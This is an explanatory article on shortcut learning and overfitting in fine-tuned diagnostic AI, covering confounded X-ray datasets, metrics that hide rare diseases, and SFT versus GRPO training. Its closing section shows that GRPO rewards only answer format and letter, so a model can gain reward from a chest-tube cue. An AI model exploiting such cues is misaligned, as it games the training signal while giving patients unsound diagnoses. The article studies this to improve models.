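# Shortcut learning and overfitting in fine-tuned diagnostic AI, and their effect on rare diseases

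## What supervised fine-tuning does and what counts as a shortcut

Diagnostic AI is software that takes information about a patient, such as an X-ray or a written case history, and returns a likely diagnosis. Developers usually start from a pretrained model, a neural network already trained on a very large body of images or text. They then train it further on medical cases paired with the correct output, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Fine-tuned models often score well on test cases from the same dataset but much worse on patients from elsewhere. One reason is shortcut learning, in which the model relies on a cue that accompanies the diagnosis in the training data but isn't evidence of the disease. Another is overfitting, in which the model fits the particular training cases too closely. Both matter for rare diseases because a dataset may contain only a handful of such patients,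 and the average score can stay high even if the model misses all of them.

### One classifier, from pretraining to testing

RAD-DINO is a neural network with about 87 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Its developers pretrained it on large collections of chest X-rays, without diagnoses or radiologists' reports. The resulting encoder turns an X-ray into a list of numbers that captures much of what is in the picture, but it cannot name a disease.

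Inácio, Proença and Neves (2026), in *From Adults to Children*, turned the encoder into a classifier by attaching a small output layer that gives five probabilities, for pneumonia, tuberculosis, lung tumour, "other diseases" and no finding. They then fine-tuned the whole network on 11,894 adult X-rays from VinDr-CXR, a public collection. Three radiologists had read each training image, and a disease counted as present if any of them reported it. Training made 100 passes through the images in batches of 32. After each batch, an optimiser adjusted every parameter slightly to reduce the loss, which measures how wrong the outputs were. The researchers used a further 2,974 adult images for validation, to choose which version of the model to keep.

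The team tested that version on held-out adult images from VinDr-CXR, where it reached an AUROC of 0.93 (1 is perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance), and on X-rays of children from a separate collection, where it reached 0.79. The adult test is in-distribution because its images come from the same source as the training data. The children's images differ from the training data in a stated way, which makes that test out-of-distribution. Clinical researchers also use the term "external validation" for testing on data from institutions that supplied none of the training data.

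Fine-tuning more of the network has different effects on different models. When Inácio and colleagues froze RAD-DINO's encoder and trained only the output layer, some 3,800 parameters, the children's score was again 0.79. When they fine-tuned all of MedCLIP, a model pretrained on medical images with text, its score on children fell from 0.79 to 0.77, while its adult score rose a little. BioViL-T, another such model, scored 0.81 on adults with a frozen encoder but 0.39 on children, which is worse than chance. Full fine-tuning raised its score on children to 0.68. Fine-tuning can therefore worsen or improve a pretrained model's performance on children, and the adult score alone does not show which has happened.

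### What the loss rewards

For a model that chooses one label per case, the usual loss is cross-entropy:

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Here N is the number of training cases, xᵢ is the input for case i, yᵢ is its correct label, and p is the probability that the model gives to that label. With natural logarithms, the loss for a case is 0.11 when the correct label gets a probability of 0.9, 0.69 at 0.5, and 4.6 at 0.01, so confident mistakes raise the loss a lot. The X-ray classifier above can report several diseases at once, so its loss treats each label as a separate yes-or-no question. If p is now the predicted probability that a disease is present, the loss adds −log p when it is present and −log(1 − p) when it is absent. Inácio and colleagues also weighted the positive cases by the ratio of negatives to positives, so positive cases of a disease present in one image out of a hundred would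 get a weight of 99.

Models that write text use the same loss one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one:

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ Σₜ log p(yᵢ,ₜ | xᵢ, yᵢ,₁ … yᵢ,ₜ₋₁)

The model predicts each token of the correct output from the case and from the correct tokens before it. Under final-answer supervision, where the correct output is only a diagnosis or an option letter, the inner sum may have a single term. If the output also includes a reasoning trace, the step-by-step text before the answer, it may have hundreds, most of them concerned with the steps. (Reinforcement learning instead rewards answers that the model itself has sampled.)

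A simple model for a yes-or-no diagnosis adds up weighted features to get a score. For each case, the slope of the loss with respect to that score is p − y, the predicted probability minus the truth. The slope for any one feature's weight is the average of (p − y) times the feature's value. Training therefore raises the weights of features that tend to be present when the model's prediction is too low. Both formulas apply equally to a shadow in the lung and a plastic tube on the skin, because they contain nothing medical.

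A chest tube can serve as a shortcut for diagnosing pneumothorax, a collapsed lung with air trapped around it, because doctors often treat the condition by inserting a tube, which is visible on the X-ray. *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (2025), a comparison of eight pretrained models, accordingly describes its pneumothorax images by whether they show a tube. Consider a hypothetical training set of 500 X-rays with a pneumothorax and 500 without, in which a tube appears in 300 of the X-rays with a pneumothorax and 20 of those without. A model with no information can do no better than predict a probability of 0.5 for every X-ray, which gives a loss of 0.69. A model that uses only the presence of a tube can predict 0.94 when there is one and 0.29 when there isn't. This lowers the loss to 0.49, and 78% of the model's diagnoses are correct.

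The shortcut also reduces how much the model learns from the treated cases. Once the model gives the 300 treated cases a probability of 0.94, p − y for each is only −0.06, so they add very little to any later correction. The model must then learn what a collapsed lung looks like almost entirely from the 200 untreated cases. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argue more generally in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that cross-entropy encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor.

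A model can learn to use a shortcut even when the medical evidence in its inputs is sufficient. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) examines a case in which a stable feature, one that stays reliable everywhere, predicts the label perfectly and the shortcut adds no information. Ordinary training by gradient descent is still biased towards models that use the shortcut. This is because cross-entropy loss keeps falling as margins widen, even after the model classifies every training case correctly. A margin is the distance by which a case falls on the right side of the boundary, and using the shortcut easily widens it for the majority of cases, where the shortcut and label agree. The argument applies to data that a linear boundary can separate, and diagnostic labels on which radiologists disagree are rarely so clean.

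### Shortcuts, overfitting and confounders

Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that works on new cases from the same source as the training data but fails on cases that differ from them systematically. They illustrate this with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with that layout. When the positions varied, it did no better than guessing, because it relied on the shapes' positions and ignored their appearance.

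Overfitting shows up earlier than a shortcut does, because an overfitted model gives correct outputs on its training cases and wrong ones on new cases from the same source. In the pneumothorax example, a model that had memorised its 1,000 X-rays would score 100% on those and about 50% on new ones from the same wards. A model using the tube rule would score 78% on both. Only X-rays taken before treatment would expose the shortcut, because with no tubes in view the model would call every patient healthy, including those with a collapsed lung.

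An in-distribution test catches overfitting only if developers keep the test patients out of both training and model selection. Seelaboyina and Khan (2026), in *Is a CNN–Transformer Ensemble Worth It When a Chest X-Ray Foundation Model*, split their images so that no patient appeared in both the training and test sets. They fine-tuned EVA-X-S, a small model pretrained on about 520,000 unlabelled chest X-rays, and noticed that its released fine-tuning script keeps whichever version scores highest on the test set. When they chose the version using validation images instead, it scored 0.828 on the test set, compared with a published 0.833. The difference is small, and they also processed the images differently. Even with this separation, an in-distribution test can't detect shortcuts, because a shortcut is as useful in the test images as in the training images.

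In medicine, a cue should count as a shortcut only if it is not evidence of the disease, a condition the stars and moons example does not need. Pneumonia may look different in a child, so a model that learned real signs of the disease in adults could fail on children without having taken a shortcut. A cue is also not a shortcut merely because radiologists do not use it, and Geirhos and colleagues allow that in medicine the aim may be to do better than people. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) offers a more formal definition, in which a feature is a shortcut only relative to another feature, and the model's performance on cases where the two conflict shows which one it wrongly relies on. This definition suits diagnosis rather well, since in an X-ray of a collapsed lung without a chest tube, the signs of collapse conflict with the absence of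 the tube.

Many shortcuts arise from a confounder, a factor linked to both the input and the label. The standard example is the hospital, which can affect both how an image looks and how likely the patient is to have the disease. Confounding also makes test results harder to interpret. In the study by Inácio and colleagues, the children's images came from a different dataset, so age and image source changed together. The labelling also differed, with one radiologist for each child's image and three for each adult training image. RAD-DINO's fall from 0.93 to 0.79 is good evidence that the classifier transfers badly, but someone would have to identify the cue before it counted as evidence of a shortcut.

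### Rare diseases and rare labels

The European threshold for a rare disease comes from the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 141/2000* (1999), under which a medicine can qualify for special support if it is for a life-threatening or chronically debilitating condition that affects no more than five in 10,000 people. About 36 million people in the EU, or one in twelve, have a rare disease, according to the European Medicines Agency's page *Orphan designation*. A replacement regulation enters into force on 23 December 2026 and mostly applies from December 2028, according to *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), a notice from EPTRI, a European network for paediatric research. The negotiated text kept the five-in-10,000 threshold.

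The US Orphan Drug Act defines a rare disease as one that affects fewer than 200,000 people in the country, according to the FDA, the US medicines regulator. Because that number is fixed while the population grows, the definition becomes stricter over time. RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, calculated that the ceiling fell from 0.085% of the population in 1983 to 0.064% in 2014.

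Both thresholds count people in a population, but machine-learning papers often use "rare" to mean a label with few examples in a dataset. Chest X-ray collections have a long tail of conditions with very few cases each. *Overview of the CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition built around that tail. Its six "rare disease classes" include scoliosis, a sideways curve of the spine that affects roughly 3% of people, sixty times the European threshold. Conversely, a specialist clinic's dataset can contain hundreds of cases of a disease that most doctors never see. Many rare diseases have no label at all. In the five-label classifier above, a patient with a rare lung disease would most likely count under "other diseases", making the disease a hidden subclass with no separate score. Success on infrequent labels is therefore weak evidence about rare diseases.

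### How the scores treat a rare disease

Precision is the share of a model's positive calls that are right, and recall is the share of true cases it finds. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low if either one is low. The counts below are invented. They describe a test of 1,000 X-rays in which a patient may have more than one condition.

| Condition | True cases | Found | False alarms | Missed | Precision | Recall | F1 |
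|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 300 | 270 | 30 | 30 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Pneumonia | 100 | 80 | 20 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| A rare disease | 10 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Micro (pooled counts) | 410 | 351 | 53 | 59 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Macro (mean of the three) | | | | | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Plain accuracy is useless for the third row. The model is right about the rare disease on 98.8% of the X-rays, but a model that never diagnosed it would be right on 99%. Micro-F1 is hardly better. If the model found all ten rare cases instead of none, with the same three false alarms, micro-F1 would rise from 0.86 to 0.87, while macro-F1 would rise from 0.57 to 0.86. That sensitivity also makes macro-F1 noisy, since a single patient changes the rare disease's recall by 0.1.

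AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen case with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it. It needs no threshold for calling a case positive, and it does not depend on how common the disease is, so it can make a model look better than it is on rare conditions. With 10 patients who have the disease and 990 who don't, an AUROC of 0.95 means that, on average, about 50 patients without the disease score higher than a patient with it. Seelaboyina and Khan report a milder example from real X-rays, in which an ensemble of five networks reached an AUROC of 0.85 for oedema (fluid in the lungs) but a precision of 0.20, meaning that four in five positive results were false.

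F1 has its own weakness, because it depends on the threshold. In the competition that Dong and colleagues describe, every team had to use a threshold of 0.5. The winning team had an AUROC of 0.93 and an F1 of 0.35, while the third-placed team had a lower AUROC, 0.88, but the best F1, 0.45. RAD-DINO also used a threshold of 0.5 in the test on children, where its macro-F1 fell from 0.65 to 0.25. Some of that fall may reflect a badly placed threshold or the different frequency of disease, rather than a loss of ability to tell sick from healthy.

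Averages over labels can still hide a shortcut, because they mix patients for whom the cue works with patients for whom it does not. Worst-group accuracy avoids this because it is the lowest accuracy in any single group. The tube rule is right about all 300 patients who have both a pneumothorax and a tube, and about all 480 who have neither. It is wrong about all 200 with an untreated pneumothorax and all 20 with a tube but no pneumothorax. Its average accuracy is 78% and its worst-group accuracy is zero. Calculating worst-group accuracy requires a record of which images show a tube.

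Researchers have offered four explanations for why fine-tuned diagnostic models fail. Some blame the datasets, arguing that the way hospitals collected and labelled cases tied diagnoses to irrelevant cues. Others blame the training target, arguing that a loss computed only on the final diagnosis cannot distinguish sound reasoning from reliance on a cue that happened to match the right answer. Critics of medical benchmarks argue that models can score well on the tests by using surface cues, so developers select the models that exploit those cues best. The fourth explanation is that rare diseases provide so few cases that a model may have too little to learn from, even when the data, the target and the test are all sound.

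## The case that flawed datasets are to blame

Fine-tuning reduces a model's loss using any feature that predicts the label. People who blame the dataset therefore argue that training has worked as designed when a model learns to recognise which hospital a case came from. They argue that the pattern is real and results from how people collected the cases. The strongest version of this view is that any network and any training method would find the same pattern, and that only different data would remove it.

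An extreme case shows why flawed datasets could be to blame. Suppose every X-ray with a disease comes from hospital A and every X-ray without it comes from hospital B. A model that recognises the hospital and a model that recognises the disease would both classify every training image correctly and have the same loss. The training method may still favour one, perhaps because a scanner's sharpness is easier to detect than a faint shadow, but the labels cannot correct it if it favours the wrong one.

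Most datasets are less extreme, so the claim can be tested. Researchers can keep the network and the loss fixed, vary how closely the cue correlates with the disease, and see whether the shortcut appears and disappears.

### Changing only the data

For an early experiment of this type, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They then fine-tuned DenseNet-121, a network pretrained on everyday photographs, to detect pneumonia. The label was positive for 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images, 1.2% of the NIH's and 1.0% of Indiana's. Part of that gap is probably because Mount Sinai's patients were sicker, since most of its images came from portable scanners, which hospitals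 use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. Another part is due to labelling, because the software used to process Mount Sinai's reports counted pneumonia as present even when a radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility.

A model trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and the NIH reached an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from the two hospitals together, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. Models trained on a single hospital's images had scored about the same on new images from that hospital (0.802 and 0.750). Pooling the data therefore did almost nothing to help the model tell which patients within a hospital had pneumonia. The higher pooled score came from sorting the images by hospital. About 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the others came from the NIH. A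 rule that ignored the X-ray and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient scored 0.861.

A separate network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the test images from Mount Sinai and the NIH. The metal markers that technicians use to show left and right were a strong clue, but the network could identify the hospital without them. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

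To test whether the pneumonia model used this information, Zech and colleagues built five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUROC, both hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
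| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the model scored on the two hospitals it was trained on, but none of that gain carried over to Indiana. When the two hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, the gap between internal and external scores nearly disappeared. Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, so its figures are rough, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced training set and 0.552 to 0.730 for the one in the top row. The internal scores are more precise and support the dataset view well, because the network and the loss were the same in every row.

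Although the model trained on the original pooled data relied on the hospital, it scored highest of the three original models in Indiana, at 0.815, compared with 0.756 for the Mount Sinai model and 0.725 for the NIH model. The intervals overlap, but confounding may have inflated the pooled model's internal score without making it worse than a model trained on a single hospital.

Using a single hospital's data does not guarantee a clean dataset either. A network identified whether portable X-rays from Mount Sinai came from a ward or the emergency department, with no errors on 6,254 test images. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%).

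More recent work has found the same effect among machines of the same model. Photoacoustic imaging sends laser pulses into tissue and records the ultrasound that the tissue emits as it absorbs the light. Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026), in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, compared four scanners of one type and found that broken sensors, electrical noise and differences in laser energy left distinct traces in each scanner's images. They then trained networks on patient images from two of the scanners. After the team corrected the known artefacts, a network still identified the scanner perfectly, and reached an AUROC of 0.98 from patches of tissue only 3 mm across.

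Bender and colleagues next trained models to detect peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the limbs, while varying the correlation φ between scanner and disease. If half the patients are ill and each scanner examines half of them, a correlation of 0.5 in either direction means that 75% of one scanner's patients are ill and 25% of the other's. A model trained at 0.5 did well on test sets with the same or a stronger correlation in the same direction, but its AUROC fell steadily as the correlation weakened and reversed. When the training correlation was 1 in either direction, the predictions depended entirely on the scanner. With no correlation in the training data, the model performed about equally well on both scanners even though the images still contained scanner traces, so these traces are harmful only when the scanner also predicts the diagnosis.

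### Sick and healthy patients from separate collections

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers built datasets close to the extreme case of hospitals A and B. They had few X-rays of infected patients, so they took the positive images from one collection and the negative images from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee reproduced this approach in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020). Their positive images were 408 X-rays that other researchers had gathered from online sources, many of them figures in scientific papers. The negative images came from an NIH collection of 112,120 X-rays. Any systematic difference between the two collections, such as lettering style or cropping, therefore predicted COVID-19.

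The resulting models did very well on held-out images from the same two collections but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. DeGrave and colleagues then built a second dataset from the Spanish images, expecting less confounding because the positives and negatives came from one region and one research team. Models trained on this dataset also did well on held-out images from it but poorly on the first dataset. The Spanish negatives came from a single hospital and the positives from several, and the two groups of images dated from different periods.

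The team tested some other possible causes of the fall in performance. They tried a small convolutional network and a logistic regression on fixed image features, because simpler models might be less prone to learn confounders, but both showed the same gap. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some of those patients may have had no visible signs of infection. The gap remained when the researchers counted only patients in whom a radiologist had noted such signs.

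They also changed individual cues by hand. In one pair of images, they swapped the left-right markers of an infected and an uninfected patient. The new marker multiplied the uninfected patient's predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million, and only four of 1,000 random patches of the same size had a larger effect. Moving the shoulders to the top of an uninfected patient's image, where they usually appeared in the positive images, also raised the predicted odds sharply.

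Some of these cues continued to work in the external test. Patients' shoulders sat higher in the positive images of both datasets, so a model that relied on shoulder position could keep part of its score in Spain without recognising the disease. Networks could also detect a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam through the chest about as well in new hospitals as in familiar ones. If either is correlated with COVID-19 in both places, it can raise the external score too. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that signs of the disease accounted for only a minority of their models' performance, though they did not measure how much the cues that still worked contributed. An external test exposes a shortcut only if the cue stops working at the new hospital, so developers need to know how the two hospitals differ.

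Later work tested the obvious remedy of collecting positive and negative patients from the same place. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) compared two COVID-19 models trained on datasets of similar size. One used COVIDx, a public dataset in which image sharpness alone distinguished positive from negative images with an AUROC of 0.84. The other used images from Henry Ford Health, an American hospital group, where the positive and negative patients had attended the same hospitals in the same months. The COVIDx model scored 1.00 on its own test images but between 0.57 and 0.61 on three outside collections. The Henry Ford model scored 0.78 internally and between 0.75 and 0.79 on the same three collections. It therefore did much better on outside images despite its lower internal score, although the datasets also differed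 in other ways, including their patients.

Changing how a model is trained does not help much when the cue and the label coincide. Some methods train a model to ignore an image's source. DeGrave and colleagues point out that these methods cannot work on merged datasets, because a model that discarded everything related to the source would also discard everything related to the disease. *XDEEP-MSI* (2021) reports a similar problem with a system for detecting microsatellite instability (MSI), a sign of faulty DNA repair, in images of bowel cancer. The tissue came on glass slides that each held samples from several patients. The developers used a debiasing method that made the model depend less on which project and which patient a sample came from. In one of the projects, the method did not reduce the model's dependence on the glass slide, because most slides there held samples of only one class.

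### Whether a different training method can rescue biased data

The training method can make a difference when the bias is partial, or when other data can help. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, using cues that come from the patient. Their networks recognised a patient's sex from a chest X-ray with an AUROC of at least 0.96 in three datasets. They told older from younger patients with an AUROC of 0.90 and 0.95 in two large public collections, and 0.72 in a smaller group of 1,296 patients with acute respiratory failure.

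The researchers then selected training cases so that one attribute matched the diagnosis exactly. In the age experiment, for example, they selected patients with and without heart failure so that one group was all 63 or over and the other all under 63. The test patients had no such pattern. In the two public collections, training on data that matched sex to pneumonia, rather than on unskewed data, lowered the AUROC on the test patients from 0.78 to 0.53 in one and from 0.82 to 0.63 in the other. A similar match between heart failure and pacemakers had no clear effect, but few patients had a pacemaker.

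Their remedy is to first train the network to diagnose pneumonia, using data in which pneumonia has no link to the attribute. The researchers then freeze the encoder and train only the last layer, which has about a thousand weights, on the skewed heart-failure data. Training on pneumonia should have taught the encoder to represent things like fluid in the lungs, which also help to diagnose heart failure, and should not have led it to emphasise age.

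With data skewed by age, ordinary fine-tuning of the whole network scored 0.66 on the unskewed test patients and the two-stage method scored 0.84. Each step seems to have contributed. Pretraining on public chest X-rays raised the score to 0.71, freezing the encoder raised it to 0.78, and the pneumonia stage raised it to 0.84. The test set had only 111 patients, so the intervals are wide (0.54 to 0.77 for ordinary fine-tuning and 0.73 to 0.92 for the two-stage method). The two-stage method also raised the score from 0.59 to 0.73 with data skewed by sex and from 0.55 to 0.78 with data skewed by body mass index.

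This is a counterexample to the strong form of the dataset view, since the heart-failure data were equally skewed in both cases. But the remedy works by bringing in better data from elsewhere. Jabbour and colleagues showed this with an artificial cue, a slight difference in image smoothing, and varied its correlation with pneumonia in the first stage. The method tolerated a small correlation, but it lost most of its advantage over ordinary fine-tuning when the correlation was strong and the cue fairly easy to detect. Even with the remedy, the heart-failure scores of the model trained on data skewed by sex still distinguished women from men with an AUROC of 0.84, down from 0.92. The remedy also requires a second diagnosis that shares visible signs with the first, which may be hard to find for an unusual disease.

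*Don't blame Dataset Shift!* argues on theoretical grounds that gradient descent is biased towards shortcuts. Combined with these results, that argument suggests that the shortcut comes from the dataset and that the training method influences how heavily the model relies on it.

Removing the cue from the images is difficult because the people who prepare a dataset may not know what the cue is. In *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided refried beans or beer, a task they chose because it was implausible. The networks reached AUROCs of 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer. The researchers traced the result to several confounding variables that the images reveal, and found that they could not simply remove the relevant features by preprocessing. An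 above-chance score on held-out images is therefore weak evidence that an X-ray contains signs of the condition in the label.

### One biomarker standing in for another

A hospital or scanner is irrelevant to a patient's biology, but tumour slides pose a harder problem because the shortcut can also be biological. These slides hold thin slices of tumour that pathologists examine under a microscope. Developers have trained models to predict a tumour's mutations from images of the slides, which would otherwise require a molecular test.

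The University of Warwick's March 2026 statement *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* describes a study of such models led by Muhammad Dawood and Fayyaz Minhas, which used more than 8,000 patient samples from breast, bowel, lung and womb cancers. Mutations in the gene BRAF, for example, often occur in tumours that also have MSI, so a model trained to detect the mutations can score well by detecting MSI instead. When the researchers tested models within one group at a time, such as tumours with MSI or high-grade breast cancers, accuracy fell substantially. For some tasks, the models were right just over 80% of the time, compared with about 75% for predictions from tumour grade alone, which pathologists already record.

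The usual design of these models encourages the substitution. *State-Aware Interaction MIL for Rare Joint Molecular Phenotype Prediction in Colorectal Cancer* (2026) notes that most studies treat each biomarker as a separate prediction task. A model trained only on BRAF labels gets no direct signal that MSI is a different property. Collecting slides more carefully would not remove the link, because the two occur together in patients. Developers would need to record both biomarkers and include enough tumours that have one without the other.

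The error matters most for people with Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that raises the risk of bowel cancer. Their tumours typically have MSI but usually lack BRAF mutations. In a bowel tumour with MSI, a BRAF mutation strongly suggests that the cancer is not inherited, so doctors use the two results together to assess whether a cancer is hereditary. A model that inferred BRAF from MSI would tend to report a mutation in a Lynch patient's tumour, wrongly suggesting that the cancer was not inherited, which could also affect the patient's relatives. People with Lynch syndrome are a hidden subclass because neither an MSI label nor a BRAF label identifies them, and the mistake would barely change the average score.

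### When a cue is legitimate

The main objection to the dataset view is that it can treat useful information as contamination. Doctors take a patient's age into account and know that some diseases are more common in one clinic than another. Jabbour and colleagues accept this, noting that older adults are generally at greater risk of pneumonia and that a model may rightly learn from a correlation that holds across populations.

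Bayes' rule shows what such information contributes:

odds of disease = odds of disease at this hospital × (probability of this image with the disease ÷ probability of this image without it)

A hypothetical lung disease affects one in 20 patients at a specialist clinic and one in 10,000 at a general hospital. A certain X-ray pattern is 200 times as common in people with the disease as in people without it. A patient with the pattern would have a 91% chance of having the disease at the clinic and a 2% chance at the general hospital, so a model that did not account for the setting would be badly wrong in at least one of them.

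The difference in prevalence between the clinic and the general hospital is legitimate evidence, but a network that infers it from the clinic's scanner is relying on a shortcut. If the general hospital buys the same scanner, the model may apply the clinic's prevalence to the hospital's patients. A developer who wants to use prevalence can enter it separately, where doctors can see and update it.

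Biological cues can mislead models in the same way. Knopp, Bender and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models*, studied peripheral artery disease, chosen because sex has a strong causal influence on how it appears. In their most skewed training set, all 24 patients with the disease were men and all 24 healthy people were women. The resulting models' AUROC was up to 0.21 lower on a test set with equal disease rates in both sexes than on one skewed like the training data. Models trained on balanced data performed consistently on all the test sets. The study was small, with 147 people in total, but it shows that a cue can be causally linked to a disease and still be unreliable. A model may legitimately use the fact that a disease is somewhat more common in men, but any part of the association that exists only because of who was included in the dataset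 is a shortcut.

Zech and colleagues warn that some cues reflect medical practice everywhere, so a model that uses them may generalise well across hospitals and still be of little clinical use. Their example is the portable scanner. Patients who need one are sicker and more likely to have pneumonia, probably in most hospitals, but the doctor who ordered the scan already knows how sick the patient is. If the model's output includes that information, the doctor may count it twice. A chest tube is a worse cue because it appears only after someone has made the diagnosis.

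The BRAF models fail for another reason. MSI is real evidence about BRAF when a doctor knows nothing else about the tumour. But when the doctor already knows that the tumour has MSI, and wants the BRAF result to help work out whether the cancer is inherited, every patient in question has MSI, so it cannot help show which of them have a BRAF mutation.

A cue is legitimate if it is available before the diagnosis, is about as strongly linked with the disease where doctors will use the model as it was in the training data, and helps to distinguish the patients the doctor is trying to tell apart. Whether age or site meets these conditions depends on how the model is used. In a national screening programme, age may help to decide whom to examine further. In a clinic where every patient is over 80, age is almost no help, and a model that owes its score to age will perform worse than that score suggests.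 Scoring the model separately within groups of patients who share the cue shows whether it relies on that cue. Zech's pooled model, for example, scored 0.931 overall but no more than 0.805 in either hospital.

### What confounded data would do to a rare disease

The diseases in these experiments are mostly common, such as pneumonia, heart failure and peripheral artery disease, so any conclusion about rare diseases is an extrapolation. The most likely link is how people find cases. Developers merged COVID-19 collections because positive images were scarce, and anyone assembling images of a rare disease faces the same scarcity for longer. The cases may come from a few specialist centres or published case reports, while healthy controls are plentiful in public collections from other hospitals.

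If every case comes from the specialist clinic and every control from general hospitals, the odds of disease at a general hospital are zero in the dataset, and under Bayes' rule no evidence from an image can raise them. In practice, a network will not learn this pattern perfectly, but it will tend to call patients healthy if their images look like the controls'. This could include patients with unrecognised disease, since they are likely to have had their X-rays at a general hospital. An internal test, which uses data from the same dataset, would not show the problem.

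Balancing the data is also harder for a rare disease. Zech and colleagues could equalize the pneumonia rates of two hospitals because each had hundreds of cases. Jabbour and colleagues point out that this kind of resampling is impossible when there are too few cases. If all 30 known cases come from one clinic, no selection of them will break the link between clinic and disease. Developers can instead take controls from the same clinic, scanned on the same machines in the same years. The Henry Ford dataset for COVID-19 was built in roughly this way. This removes the clinic as a cue, but the model still has only 30 examples to learn the disease from.

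## The case that training on final answers is to blame, and the results against it

One experiment suggests that the training method, as well as the dataset, affects whether a model learns a shortcut. Some developers of medical vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, trained one pretrained model by two methods, using the same images, questions and correct answers. The resulting models did almost equally well on familiar images, but one did far worse on unfamiliar ones. The developers blame its training method, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on final answers alone, which shows the model no reasoning.

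### Where the claim comes from

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MedVLM-R1*, argue that supervising a model only on the answer does little to encourage reasoning and tends to cause overfitting and shortcut learning. They use reinforcement learning instead. The model writes its own reasoning trace and answer, and training makes that response more likely if the answer is right. They argue that the model has to find its own way to the answer because it has no trace to copy. Lai, Zhong and colleagues (2025) make the same case in *Med-R1*. Both teams considered fine-tuning on expert reasoning traces, but thought these too expensive to produce at scale in medicine.

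Both also rely on an experiment from outside medicine. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained models with SFT or reinforcement learning on an arithmetic card game and a navigation task, then tested them under different rules and visual conditions. Models trained by reinforcement learning coped with the changes much better than models trained by SFT, which seemed to have memorised the training rules. However, the reinforcement learning started from a model that had already had SFT, which it needed to produce answers in a stable format. The experiment therefore supports adding reinforcement learning to SFT, but Pan and Lai's teams went further and left SFT out.

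### How GRPO works

Both medical teams used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each training question, the current model writes several answers, with some randomness so that they differ. Pan and colleagues sampled six answers per question, and Lai and colleagues sampled four. A fixed rule then gives each answer a reward. In MedVLM-R1, an answer gets one point for layout if the reasoning and the final choice are each in their marked place, with no text outside those places. It gets another point for the correct option letter, or half a point if the choice is right but includes extra text.

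GRPO next compares each answer's reward with the rewards of the other answers to the same question. The result is called the advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Suppose a question shows an X-ray of a collapsed lung with a chest tube, the correct option is B, and the model writes the four answers below. Their rewards have a mean of 1.25 and a standard deviation of 0.83.

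| Hypothetical answer | Layout | Letter | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describes the edge of the collapsed lung and chooses B | 1 | 1 | 2 | +0.90 |
| Mentions the chest tube and chooses B | 1 | 1 | 2 | +0.90 |
| Describes clear lungs and chooses C | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.30 |
| Chooses C without using the required layout | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.51 |

The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. For each answer, it maximises

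min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − β × KL

Here ρᵢ is the answer's probability under the updated model divided by its probability before the update. The clipping limits how far a single update can go. With ε at 0.2, for example, making a good answer more than 20% more likely brings no further benefit. The KL term measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the one that training started from, and β sets the strength of the penalty for that movement.

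An answer based on the chest tube gets the same advantage as one based on the collapsed lung itself. The reward doesn't depend on the content of the reasoning, so GRPO in this form also supervises only the final answer. If it produces fewer shortcuts than SFT, that can't be because it checks the reasoning.

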